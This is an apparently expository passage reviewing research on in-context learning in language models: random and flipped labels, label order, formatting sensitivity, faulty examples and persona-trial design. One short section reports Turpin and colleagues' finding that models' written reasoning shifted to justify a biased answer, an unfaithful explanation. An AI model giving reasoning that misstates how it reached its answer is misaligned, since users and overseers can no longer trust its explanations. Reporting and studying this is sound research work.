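Suppose a prompt contains four short film reviews, each followed by a label, and then a new review with no label, "The best film I have seen this year". The table shows four ways to label the examples.

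| Review in the prompt | Correct | Random | Flipped | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joy from start to finish | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| I walked out after an hour | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| Dull and far too long | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| Funny, warm and clever | positive | positive | negative | foo |

When the examples have correct labels, a model can label the new review correctly by either task recognition or task learning, so we can't tell from its score which it used.

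When the labels are random, a model can't learn the task from the examples. The reviews and the two label words still point to sentiment classification, but the pairing contains no information, so any advantage over a prompt without examples must come from something else. When the labels are flipped, recognizing the task and learning it from the examples lead to different answers. Given a favorable new review, a model that relies on training will answer "positive", while one that follows the examples will answer "negative". If researchers keep scoring by the ordinary labels, a model that follows the swap on a two-way task will score well below 50%. Meaningless labels such as "foo" give no hint about the task. Nothing in training connects praise with "foo", so a model can only get that answer from the pairs.

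Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, define pure task recognition with an equation. For examples (x₁, y₁) … (x_K, y_K) and a new input x,

P(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = P(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ}).

The right-hand side contains the inputs and the labels but not how they are paired. In the table, the correct, random and flipped columns each have two "positive" and two "negative" labels. Under pure recognition, the predicted answer and its probability are therefore the same for all three.

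### Random labels on familiar tasks

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found something close to that. They took six models, ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, and used each in two ways. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the text, P(y | x). The channel method picks the label that makes the text most probable, P(x | y). They tested these 12 set-ups on up to 26 datasets (16 classification and 10 multiple choice), normally with 16 examples in the prompt.

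Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. In three of the four combinations of model and task type, the models kept 92% to 100% of the improvement from correct examples. The exception was classification with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. Its performance fell by nearly 10% but was still better than with no examples.

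They then changed other parts of the examples to find out which ones helped. Replacing the texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points for the direct method but by no more than 2 for the channel method, presumably because the channel method never has to produce a label. Prompts with only the texts or only the labels did about as well as prompts with no examples, or worse. The paired format was therefore important, and prompts that kept it could retain much of the benefit even when the texts or the labels were replaced. In the best case, unrelated sentences paired at random with the right set of labels kept 95% of the gain.

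That figure comes from classification with MetaICL, a model with 774 million weights that its developers had trained specifically on prompts full of examples. In multiple choice, it kept 82% of the gain. With the channel method, pairing genuine texts with random English words kept 75% to 87% of the gain in MetaICL and GPT-J. Random labels also affected MetaICL less than any other model, with a loss of under one point. Training a small model to use examples had apparently made it depend more on their format and less on their content, which the learning account does not easily explain.

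Min and colleagues concluded that whether models learn from a prompt depends on the definition of learning. Their results suggest that models do not learn new tasks if learning means picking up the correspondence between inputs and labels, but models do learn if it includes adapting to the kind of text, the set of answers and the format. Min and colleagues agreed with Reynolds and McDonell that examples help a model locate a task it has already learned, but considered examples the least ambiguous way to do so.

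Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that averages over many datasets hide large differences between them. For each of 17 classification datasets, they varied the percentage s of correct labels in the prompt and fitted a straight line to the accuracy y:

y = β₀ + β₁s.

The slope β₁ is the number of points of accuracy lost for each percentage point of labels made wrong. On an easy two-way task, a model that followed the labels would go from nearly 100% accuracy to nearly 0%, a slope close to 1, while a model that only recognized the task would have a slope of 0. Under their own settings, Yoo and colleagues found an average slope of 0.309. Individual slopes ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, the highest being on a hate speech dataset. With GPT-J, accuracy on hate speech differed by as much as 80 points between entirely correct and entirely wrong labels.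 Accuracy with wrong labels was therefore at most 20%, which suggests that the model was following them, since ignoring them would have lowered accuracy less.

Their second measure gives the share of the improvement from examples that depends on correct labels:

(accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no examples).

If a model scored 50% with no examples, 60% with randomly labeled examples and 65% with correctly labeled ones, correct labels would account for 5 of the 15 points gained, or a third. This share varied widely between datasets.

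Two of their findings help to explain the disagreement. The channel method was less sensitive to wrong labels than the direct method. Datasets with low sensitivity also tended to be ones on which the model barely beat guessing even with correct labels, so accuracy could not fall much further. Min and colleagues had noted that several of their direct set-ups were no better than guessing on many datasets, and had given those results less weight. They also acknowledged some larger losses, the worst being nearly 14 points for GPT-J on financial sentiment. The small losses from random labels were therefore real, but their size depended partly on which tasks and methods were averaged.

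### Swapped and meaningless labels in larger models

Model size explains more of the disagreement. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested five model families on seven tasks, usually with 16 examples per class. They flipped a growing share of the example labels but still scored answers against the original ones. Small models' accuracy hardly changed, but the accuracy of text-davinci-002, from OpenAI's early InstructGPT family, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped.

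A model that reversed all its predictions would have scored 9.7%. Text-davinci-002 scored 22.5%, which means it reversed about 84% of its predictions if it was equally likely to reverse right and wrong ones. PaLM, a Google family of base models, fell as low as 31%. The GPT-3 base models, including the largest, fell only to about chance, as if the ordinary and flipped labels had cancelled out.

Replacing the labels with "foo" and "bar" reduced accuracy only a little in large models but much more in small ones. The difference was largest on hard tasks. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters scored close to chance, while the 540-billion version scored well above it. In OpenAI's Codex family, the two smaller models also scored around chance, and the largest scored over 80%. On easier tasks, such as classifying film reviews,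 even small models could score above chance with meaningless labels.

Instruction tuning, a form of post-training on tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM models better at learning arbitrary labels but also more reliant on the ordinary meanings of "positive" and "negative". With meaningless labels, the tuned 8-billion-parameter model did 9.6 points better than its base version and almost matched the 62-billion-parameter base model. But when every label was flipped, none of the tuned models followed the new labels often enough to score below chance. This second effect may not be general, since text-davinci-002 had also been post-trained and followed the flipped labels more closely than any PaLM model. OpenAI had not disclosed enough about how it made that model for Wei and colleagues to isolate the cause.

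Pan and colleagues separated task recognition from task learning across 16 datasets and three model families, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT. They compared correct labels, random labels and abstract labels, mainly numbers. The models already tended slightly to treat "0" as negative, so the researchers reassigned the numbers for each prompt. With random labels, accuracy barely changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples. With abstract labels, small models gained little from extra examples, while large models improved steadily.

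The largest models performed better with abstract labels than with random ones once the prompt had more than 16 examples. This happened even though the random-label prompts described the task in natural wording and the abstract-label prompts did not. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with numbers as with correct words, but LLaMA-65B still did somewhat worse with numbers. The models learned more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

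These results suggest that the findings of Min and colleagues are a special case. Most of their models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and their standard prompt had 16 examples. At that scale, recognition accounted for most of the benefit, but a larger model given more examples could also use the pairing of inputs with labels.

### Preferences that persist from pretraining

Accuracy is a coarse measure of how much examples change a model's predictions. If the probability of the right label drops from 95% to 55% on a two-way task, accuracy stays the same. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured probabilities. They also found a way to track the effect of each example in a single pass. A transformer computes a prediction at every position in its input, including the position just before each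 label, so one pass gives its predictions after no examples, one example, two, and so on up to the input limit.

The study covered nine tasks and the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon model families. Where a model could beat guessing with correct labels, random labels almost always lowered the average log probability of the right answer. LLaMA-2-70B did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. On film reviews, the difference was 0.51. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability of the right label was about 0.6 times what it was with correct labels, a large change that might barely show in accuracy. The effect grew with the number of examples, which Min and colleagues had mostly held at 16.

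Kossen and colleagues then used a task that no model could have seen in training. Given a message from a private exchange between two of the researchers, the model had to identify who wrote it. Training might have taught it that people write differently, but not how these two wrote. Every model except the instruction-tuned Falcon-7B did better than chance, and the larger models were more successful. This is better evidence of learning than meaningless labels on film reviews, where the model can already make the distinction and only has to attach new names to it.

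Models learned to predict flipped labels better than chance, but their predictions remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and the improvement levelled off. When "A" and "B" stood for the two classes, models learned either assignment equally well, faster than the flipped labels but more slowly than the ordinary ones. Telling the model that the labels were flipped helped at first but made no difference once the prompt contained many examples. Kossen and colleagues concluded that examples can't remove the effect of preferences from pretraining, and disputed Wei and colleagues' claim that large models override those preferences.

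The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Wei and colleagues counted how often a model gave the flipped answer, and a model can do so most of the time while being less sure of that answer than of an ordinary one. Kossen and colleagues could only test as many examples as fit within their models' input limits. If each extra example adds less evidence than the last, as in the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, slow progress can look like a plateau. The experiment by Kossen and colleagues rules out full adjustment within those limits, but it cannot show that the failure is "permanent".

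They also changed the labelling rule partway through the prompt. Some prompts had N ordinary labels followed by N flipped ones, some had the reverse order, and some alternated. After 2N examples, the models had seen equal evidence for each rule in all three cases, but they tended to follow whichever rule had come last. An ideal learner would give every example the same weight.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, tried to identify when wrong labels matter. They sorted cases by whether the model recognised the task, judged from its internal activity, and whether any example resembled the new question. The models ranged from GPT2-XL to Falcon-40B. When a model recognised the task and no example was similar, random labels did little harm, and one example worked nearly as well as many. When a model did not recognise the task, it tended to copy the label of a similar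 example, right or wrong, or the first label in the prompt if no example was similar.

In the remaining case, the model recognises the task and the prompt contains a similar example. Zhao and colleagues tested an extreme version by putting the question itself in the prompt with a wrong answer. One prompt listed the colours of fruit, gave "gold" for a lime, and ended with the same question about the lime. Smaller models tended to copy the wrong answer, whereas larger ones more often relied on what they had learned in training.

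This can be reconciled with Wei and colleagues' finding that larger models followed wrong labels more, because the prompts provide different evidence. One wrong colour among correct ones looks like a slip, while 32 flipped labels out of 32 form a consistent rule. A model that was better at inferring rules from examples would disregard the slip and follow the rule.

### Pictures that contradict expectation

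The text experiments above all used models from 2023 or earlier. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether examples can overcome expectations from training in newer models that take both images and text. Its main experiment used only correct answers, but the pictures conflicted with what the models expected. For example, a model shown a peacock with three legs often answers two when asked how many legs it has.

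The questions covered five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, judging which way an object faces, and judging where one object is relative to another. The pictures included 650 ordinary ones and 510 altered ones that contradicted a model's likely default answer. Wang and colleagues produced both kinds with Google's Gemini, so that an artificial look would not give the altered ones away. They kept a picture only if two people who did not know the intended answer both chose that answer. Prompts contained up to 32 examples, balanced as far as possible between the possible answers and between ordinary and altered pictures, so a model could gain little by favouring the most common answer.

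The Qwen3-VL models they tested ranged from 2 billion to 235 billion weights. In the largest, 16 examples raised accuracy on altered pictures by 27.2 points and on ordinary pictures by 2.9. In the 32-billion version, the changes were +15.1 and −1.6. The 4-billion and 8-billion versions gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on altered pictures. Five model families with around 30 billion weights all improved overall, by between 9.7 and 30.3 points. (Weighting the reported gains on the five tasks by the number of altered pictures gives about 23 points for the largest Qwen3-VL model rather than 27. In every task, though, altered pictures still gained much more than ordinary ones.)

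Wang and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct colour or leg count in Qwen3-VL 32B and Gemma-4 31B. With no examples, many correct leg counts on altered pictures had a probability close to zero. With 16 examples, their probabilities rose substantially, and the probability of the correct colour rose to nearly one. Probabilities on ordinary pictures hardly changed. Accuracy on leg counts in altered pictures rose from 4.2% to 35.8% for Qwen3-VL 32B and from 21.3% to 70.1% for Gemma-4 31B.

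The near-zero probabilities mean that pass@k can underestimate a latent ability. If the right answer almost never appears without examples, even many attempts at the bare question may miss it, although the same weights can produce it when the prompt contains examples.

To test whether examples help only when a model already has the ability, Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL to count sets of 8 to 16 plain shapes, which is hard for models even without a misleading animal. Examples did not reliably improve accuracy, and it fell for some numbers, including 10 and 15. This fits the elicitation account well, because sixteen examples could stop a model from answering "two" by default but could not make it good at counting.

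The examples may also have clarified the question. "How many legs does this animal have?" could refer to the picture or the species, and examples with altered animals show that it refers to the picture. Part of the gain did not require altered animals. Across all the leg pictures, Qwen3-VL 32B scored 32.1% with no examples, 43.5% with examples of counting plain shapes, and 54.4% with the standard examples. Replacing the example pictures with blanks lowered the score to 28.4%, so a longer prompt in the right format was not enough.

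One of their control tests nearly repeats the experiment of Min and colleagues. On simple pictures, 32 examples with shuffled answers reduced the 235-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 81.1% to 57.5%. The 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%. As with text, wrong pairings affected the large model much more.

### Which accounts the labels trouble

Min and colleagues found that most of the benefit of examples remained when the labels were random, even though random labels contain no rule to learn. Supporters of the learning account can attribute this to small models being poor learners, and results from larger models support this explanation, but it doesn't explain why random labels helped small models at all. In tests by Pan and colleagues, random labels helped small models about as much as large ones, so that part of the benefit must come from recognition.

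Flipped labels are an equally serious problem for pure recognition. If the model only recognised the task, swapping all the labels should not change its answers when each class has the same number of examples, yet text-davinci-002 lost 68 points. A defender could widen the definition of recognition to include recognising both a familiar task and the familiar operation of giving the opposite answer. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call learning may be "an advanced form" of recognition. Choosing between the usual and the swapped labels also takes only one bit of information, so following the swap requires very little learning. The private messages are harder to explain as recognition, though even there the model may only have been selecting among features of style that it already knew.

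The conditioning account also has difficulty explaining the results for small models. Random labels look like careless work, so a model that imitates its prompt should answer carelessly. Kossen and colleagues suggest that capable models might detect that the labels are random and imitate this. That would explain why random labels hurt larger models more, but the learning account would explain it too, since a model that learns better from examples is more easily misled by bad ones.

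A Bayesian model can fit nearly all of these results. Suppose a task has two labels and two possible rules, the usual one and the swapped one, and the usual rule starts out 1,000 times as probable. Suppose also that the model treats each label in the prompt as following the true rule with probability r. Each label that fits the usual rule then multiplies the odds of that rule by r/(1 − r), and each swapped label divides them by the same amount.

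With random labels, the two kinds roughly cancel, so the odds stay near 1,000 to 1 and accuracy hardly changes, as Min and colleagues found. With 32 swapped labels and r = 0.6, the odds shrink by a factor of 1.5³², or about 430,000. The swapped rule is then around 430 times as probable as the usual one, and the model behaves like text-davinci-002. With r = 0.52, the odds shrink by a factor of only 13, so the usual rule is still 77 times as probable as the swapped one, and the model behaves like a small one. Adding a third possibility, that the labels have nothing to do with the texts, would produce the loss of confidence that Kossen and colleagues measured.

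This success is less impressive than it looks, because each value of r was chosen to fit a known result. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) has the same weakness. It uses a Dirichlet model, which in effect gives each possible next word an initial count and adds to the counts as evidence comes in. It presents language models' rapid adaptation to flipped and meaningless labels as consistent with Bayesian learning. Wang and colleagues also describe their results with the same form of sum over hidden possibilities that Xie and colleagues used. If one framework can accommodate both models that ignore flipped labels and models that follow them, neither result is much evidence for it.

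A Bayesian account would explain more if researchers estimated r for a particular model from one experiment and used it to predict the result of another, such as how many flipped labels it takes to change that model's answers. The tests that changed the rule partway through the prompt are harder to explain, because equal numbers of usual and swapped labels cancel in any order in the two-rule model. A further assumption is needed to explain why real models favoured whichever rule came last.

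## Experiments on copying format, order and mistakes

The preference for whichever labelling rule came last is one of several effects of examples that have little to do with the task. Examples also have a layout, an order and a balance of labels that their writer may never have considered, and they may contain mistakes. A model that copies these features can do badly on a task it handles well under another prompt.

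### Label frequency and order

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) tested a prompt containing four labelled film reviews, with the reviews in every possible order. On the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

To find out why, they counted how often the model answered "Positive" on a test set in which half the reviews were positive. It favoured labels that were common in the prompt and labels near the end. After three positive examples followed by one negative, nearly 90% of its answers were "Negative", so position could outweigh frequency. The model showed the same biases when completing statements of fact. It repeated one of the four answers in the prompt 50.2% of the time, when it should have done so only 24.7% of the time, and it overused the last two answers more than the first two.

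A single example can be worse than none. When GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 topics, its average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues attribute such drops to the model repeating the example's label. Training, rather than the prompt, also biased the model towards some labels. It chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the topics were equally common in the test.

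Their correction starts by replacing the new review with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". In one prompt with two examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive and 38.2% of being negative, although neither label fits it better. The correction divides each label's probability by the figure for "N/A" and picks the larger result. Suppose the model gives a real review a 58% probability of being positive. The scores are then

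Positive: 0.58 / 0.618 ≈ 0.94
Negative: 0.42 / 0.382 ≈ 1.10

and the answer changes from "Positive" to "Negative". With two labels, this amounts to raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. In log odds, it subtracts log(0.618 / 0.382), or about 0.48, whatever the review.

The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. On another prompt, where GPT-3 answered "Positive" far too often, moving the cut-off to 68% would have given 94% accuracy. The model could distinguish good reviews from bad ones, and the low score came from a constant bias towards one label. This is good evidence for latent ability, because "N/A" contains no information about films. However, according to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), the estimate of the bias can be inaccurate in tasks that involve several sentences. Later methods try to improve the estimate, for example by using random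 words from the task's own texts.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues tested all 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021). On film reviews, some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Correcting for a constant bias toward certain answers raised accuracy, but the differences between orders remained large, so that bias doesn't fully explain them. Adding more examples did not remove the differences either.

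Good orders did not carry over from one model to another. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next size down. Between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3, the rank correlation of the orders' scores was only 0.05. On the easiest task, film reviews, scores varied less across prompts for the larger GPT-3, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points compared with 10.7 for the smaller one. But the larger model still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points when separating subjective sentences from objective ones.

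Since the worst example orders mostly produced answers skewed towards one label, Lu and colleagues could find better orders without labelled test data. They had the model write new sentences, discarded the labels it gave them, and used entropy to measure how evenly each order spread the answers across labels. Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each label's share of the answers. An even split between two labels has an entropy of 1 bit, and a split of 95% to 5% has 0.29 bits. Choosing high-entropy orders raised the largest GPT-2's average accuracy on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%. The method suits tasks where the true labels are about equally common.

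These figures are for models from 2019 and 2020, but order remains a problem in more recent work. *Order Matters* (2025) stresses that order is important and that it is difficult to find one that works everywhere.

### Spacing and punctuation

Formatting changes that wouldn't matter to a human reader can have equally large effects. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the spacing, punctuation, capitalization and numbering of prompts for 53 tasks, but kept the same examples in the same order. They measured the spread, which is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst.

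In one task, LLaMA-2-7B classified passages into four types of stereotype after seeing one example. It scored 82.6% when the words "passage" and "answer" had no colon after them and 4.3% when they did. Guessing among four equally common types would score 25%, so the colons must have pushed the model towards particular wrong answers. On another task, removing the space after a double colon raised accuracy from 41.8% to 61.6%.

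Such cases are extreme. With ten formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, although it exceeded 70 on some tasks. A search over 320 formats found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 for GPT-3.5. For a compressed version of LLaMA-2-70B, the median was 17.1 and the maximum 87.6, though the two models' answers were scored differently. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the problem. These models, too, date from 2023 or earlier.

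Sclar and colleagues also tested whether the formats that worked followed a pattern. They made two small changes to a format in a row and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about 33% of cases, which is what chance would produce. Formats that worked well for one model often did not work well for another.

None of the three accounts explains this well. The task is equally clear with or without a colon, and the examples contain the same rule. Under the conditioning account, an odd layout might hurt performance because it suggests a careless writer, but then the same layouts should hurt most models trained on similar text. The same argument applies to example order, since the orders that worked well differed even between two sizes of GPT-3. These effects seem more likely to be quirks of how particular networks process text.

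If an expert role raises a score by three points, the gain is smaller than the usual effect of changing the punctuation, so a convincing comparison of prompts has to be repeated in several formats.

### Correct examples that lower accuracy

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used examples that were always correct but differed in style from the question. In a test on film reviews, they edited the examples to reverse their meaning and updated the labels to match. A sentence that called a film wonderful might become "I can't say this film is wonderful", with the label "negative". Each prompt had 32 examples and an explicit instruction to judge sentiment.

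The control prompts replaced the reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east". The table shows accuracy on ordinary reviews for prompts with no examples, ordinary examples, only neutral facts, or only edited reviews.

| Model | No examples | Ordinary | Neutral facts | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 85.6% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 95.1% | 66.0% |
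| Gemma-4 2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% |

Irrelevant text did much less harm than the edited reviews, so distraction alone can't explain the drop. The model more likely learned too narrow a rule. If words of praise keep appearing next to "negative", a model may associate praise with that label and then misjudge a review that simply praises a film.

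The reverse test supports this. On edited sentences, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% with no examples, 46.1% after 32 ordinary examples and 93.9% after 32 edited ones. Good examples had therefore suppressed an ability that the model showed without examples. The conditioning account doesn't explain this easily, because neither set of examples looks like the work of a bad writer. The learning account explains it better, because each set supports a crude rule that fails on the other kind of sentence. But it doesn't explain the results for the smallest models. Qwen3.5-2B did worse on edited sentences after edited examples (15.8%) than after ordinary ones (39.2%).

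The position of the edited examples also had a less consistent effect than it had for GPT-3. When 24 of the 32 examples were edited, Llama-2-7B scored 88% with the edited ones scattered through the prompt and about 78% with all of them at the end. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell most when they were at the start, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 100% wherever they were placed.

Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to example logic problems and shuffled their premises, but left the reasoning and answers unchanged. When all eight examples were cluttered this way, accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 74.5% to 67.6% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 75.2% to 71.5% for the 72B version. Both models still did much better than with no examples, when they scored 56.5% and 59.3%. Among newer models, Gemma-4 31B lost 1.3 points and Qwen3.5-27B, with its thinking mode switched off, lost half a point.

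The reasoning in the logic examples was sound, so the models had no mistakes to copy. Distraction is a reasonable explanation here, and it also fits the smaller losses in stronger models.

### Worked solutions with invalid steps

The conditioning account predicts that bad reasoning in the examples will lead to bad reasoning in the answer. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested this with worked solutions to arithmetic problems, extending Sewon Min's earlier work on random labels to reasoning.

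One problem gives Leah 32 chocolates and her sister 42, and asks how many are left after they eat 35. A valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version also reaches the correct answer, but its steps don't justify it. It finds that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 10 and 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

The main model was text-davinci-002, which followed flipped labels so readily in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. On 800 problems from GSM8K, it scored 15.4% when the examples had only answers, 48.5% when they had valid steps and 39.5% when they had invalid ones. Invalid steps therefore kept

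(39.5 − 15.4) / (48.5 − 15.4) ≈ 73%

of the benefit of valid steps. (The paper's figure of "over 80-90%" compares total scores, not gains.) On factual questions that required several steps, the share was about 76%.

The model did not copy the bad logic in the examples. Its steps were nearly always valid when its answer was right, and when its answer was wrong, it made much the same kinds of errors as it did after valid examples, such as leaving out a step or misunderstanding the question. In 62 of the 196 arithmetic problems on which the two prompts gave different results, only the invalid examples led to the right answer.

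Other features of the examples mattered much more. When both the numbers and the wording of the worked steps were unrelated to the question, accuracy fell to 11.0%, lower than with no steps at all. In 15 of the 20 outputs that Wang and colleagues checked, the model's reasoning was also irrelevant to its question, so it had copied the examples' irrelevance, though not their invalid arithmetic. Scrambling the order of the steps also reduced accuracy considerably, to 23.1%.

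Wang and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly elicit reasoning skills from pretraining. The results fit that view well, since a model that had learned the demonstrated procedure would have produced nonsense with a correct-looking ending. The effect of irrelevant steps is also compatible with elicitation, because such steps could make it unclear whether the reasoning should be about the question. None of the changes had a significant effect in Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained directly on this kind of worked solution.

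The conditioning account can explain the result only with an extra assumption. Perhaps few people write nonsensical steps that reach the right answer, so the prompt did not match any familiar kind of bad author. The 175-billion-weight GPT-3 had also gained little from worked solutions in preliminary tests, and text-davinci-002, a post-trained model, may have had a stronger tendency to reason correctly whatever the examples looked like.

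### Examples whose answer is always (A)

A pattern in the example answers can affect a model more than flawed reasoning in the examples. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models correctly answered multiple-choice examples in which the answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their written reasoning shifted to support that answer.

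*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes related tests. In one, a black square marks the correct option in every example and a wrong option in the final question. In another, the prompt contains the final question itself with a wrong answer, along with an instruction to ignore any incorrect labels. A third asks the model to judge bets. In the examples, good bets win and bad bets lose, but in the final question a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. A model that has started judging bets by their results will answer wrongly.

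These patterns are a problem for the claim that examples only identify a task, but they don't favour conditioning over learning. "Answer the question" and "choose (A)" both fit every example, so a model that learns from examples could arrive at either rule. A calculation with invented numbers shows when the wrong rule should become more probable. Suppose "choose (A)" starts out 1,000 times less probable than the proper rule. If the model gives each correct answer a probability of 60%, each example makes "choose (A)" 1/0.6 times more probable relative to the proper rule, and after 14 examples it is the more probable of the two. If the model is 95% sure of each answer, the same 14 examples only double the odds, and "choose (A)" is still about 500 times less probable.

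On this reasoning, shortcuts should mislead models mainly on questions that are hard for them, so a test could underestimate a model's ability most where the result matters most. The errors also lean towards (A), which helps to rule out distraction, since confusion alone would not make a model choose (A) more often.

### Buggy code

The best evidence for the conditioning account comes from code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's Codex models, which were trained on public code. They used 158 short programming problems, each with a description and a set of tests, and wrote subtly faulty solutions for 30 of them. Each prompt contained three problems with either correct or faulty solutions, followed by a new problem.

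The faults were common programming mistakes, such as stopping a loop one step too early or mistyping a single character. One function was supposed to list the planets between any two that the user named. It worked for Jupiter and Neptune but returned nothing for Earth and Mercury, because the programmer had forgotten that the user might name the outer planet first.

Codex wrote worse code after faulty examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider in larger models. Some prompts included a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs, but this helped only a little. Codex also wrote significantly worse code with no examples than with correct ones, so its default performance did not show its full ability.

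The elicitation account has difficulty explaining this result. The model wrote better code after correct examples, so it had the ability, and the description of each new function was the same under both prompts, so the task should have been clear. The conditioning account predicts the result. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that in the training data, code with bugs is more likely to be followed by more bugs. A model that predicts text accurately should therefore continue faulty code with faulty code, even if it could write something better.

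A defender of elicitation can reply that the faulty examples may have distracted Codex, as clutter did in the logic problems. Chen and colleagues thought distraction was unlikely to be a large factor, because public code contains plenty of similar mistakes. The growing gap is further evidence against distraction, since confusing prompts usually affect larger models less. But the gap could also grow if faulty examples affected every model in the same proportion. If they reduced every model's score by a quarter, the gap would grow from 5 to 15 points as the score after correct examples rose from 20% to 60%. Larger Codex models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones after faulty examples.

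Another reply is that Codex misinterpreted the task and treated the examples as a request for code of the same quality. The instruction to write correct code, given in a comment, was supposed to prevent this, but Codex had been trained to continue code, not to follow instructions, and code does not always do what its comments say. Chen and colleagues assumed that a little further training would make the model recognise the instruction, but did not test this. The reply also concedes much to the conditioning account, because a model that treats every sample of text as a request for more of the same behaves just as that account predicts.

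The kinds of mistake Codex made would be better evidence than their number. If it was imitating its examples, loops that stop too early in the prompt should lead to more of the same in its output, whereas if it was distracted, it should make errors of all kinds. The reported comparison covers only how often the code was correct, so it can't distinguish imitation from distraction. A control with unusual but correct code would also help, as the neutral facts did for film reviews.

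The contrast with invalid arithmetic suggests that the conditioning account applies more narrowly. Codex had no post-training as an assistant and was given a common kind of flawed text, while text-davinci-002 had been post-trained and was given a kind of nonsense that hardly anyone writes. Either difference could explain why only Codex reproduced the poor quality of its examples. Testing both kinds of flaw on a base model and its post-trained version would separate the two explanations.

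## Benchmark trials of expert and novice personas

A persona prompt tests the conditioning account more directly than faulty code in a prompt does, because it states what kind of author is writing instead of leaving the model to infer it. If a model writes as the stated author would, a novice role should lower its accuracy, and an expert role should raise it wherever the model's default accuracy is below an expert's. Researchers have run such trials since 2023, nearly always on post-trained models, and have reported gains, losses and no effect. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they designed the trials.

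### What a fair trial requires

To test whether "You are a physics expert" helps a model with 200 physics questions, a tester should ask the same questions with and without the role, because scores vary far more between questions than between prompts. The tester should also try an expert in the wrong field, such as law, to see whether any gain comes from the expertise or just from the extra sentence. A novice role tests whether a persona can also lower the score. The tester should also check the baseline for a default system prompt, since many chat models come with one that already describes a helpful assistant.

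*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) tested 162 personas on seven models, with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" as a control. For every model and dataset, results varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases. Personas therefore affect results more than simple rewording does, though greater variation does not necessarily mean better answers.

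Because models sample their answers at random, each question also needs several runs. Let p be the model's typical accuracy, and let τ be the standard deviation of the role's true effect from one question to another. With n questions and m runs of each question under each prompt, the standard error of the average difference is roughly

√{ [τ² + 2p(1 − p)/m] / n }.

With 200 questions, p = 0.5 and τ = 0.2, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points for one run and 1.7 points for 25 runs. A difference usually must be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant, so a trial with one run per question would miss most effects smaller than 10 points. Unlimited runs would reduce the standard error only to 1.4 points, because the remaining error comes from the choice of questions.

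A trial of ten roles on six models involves 60 comparisons with the baseline. If no role had any effect, the usual 5% threshold would still produce three false findings on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Choosing the best role after seeing the scores causes the same problem but is harder for readers to spot.

### Early gains and an early null result

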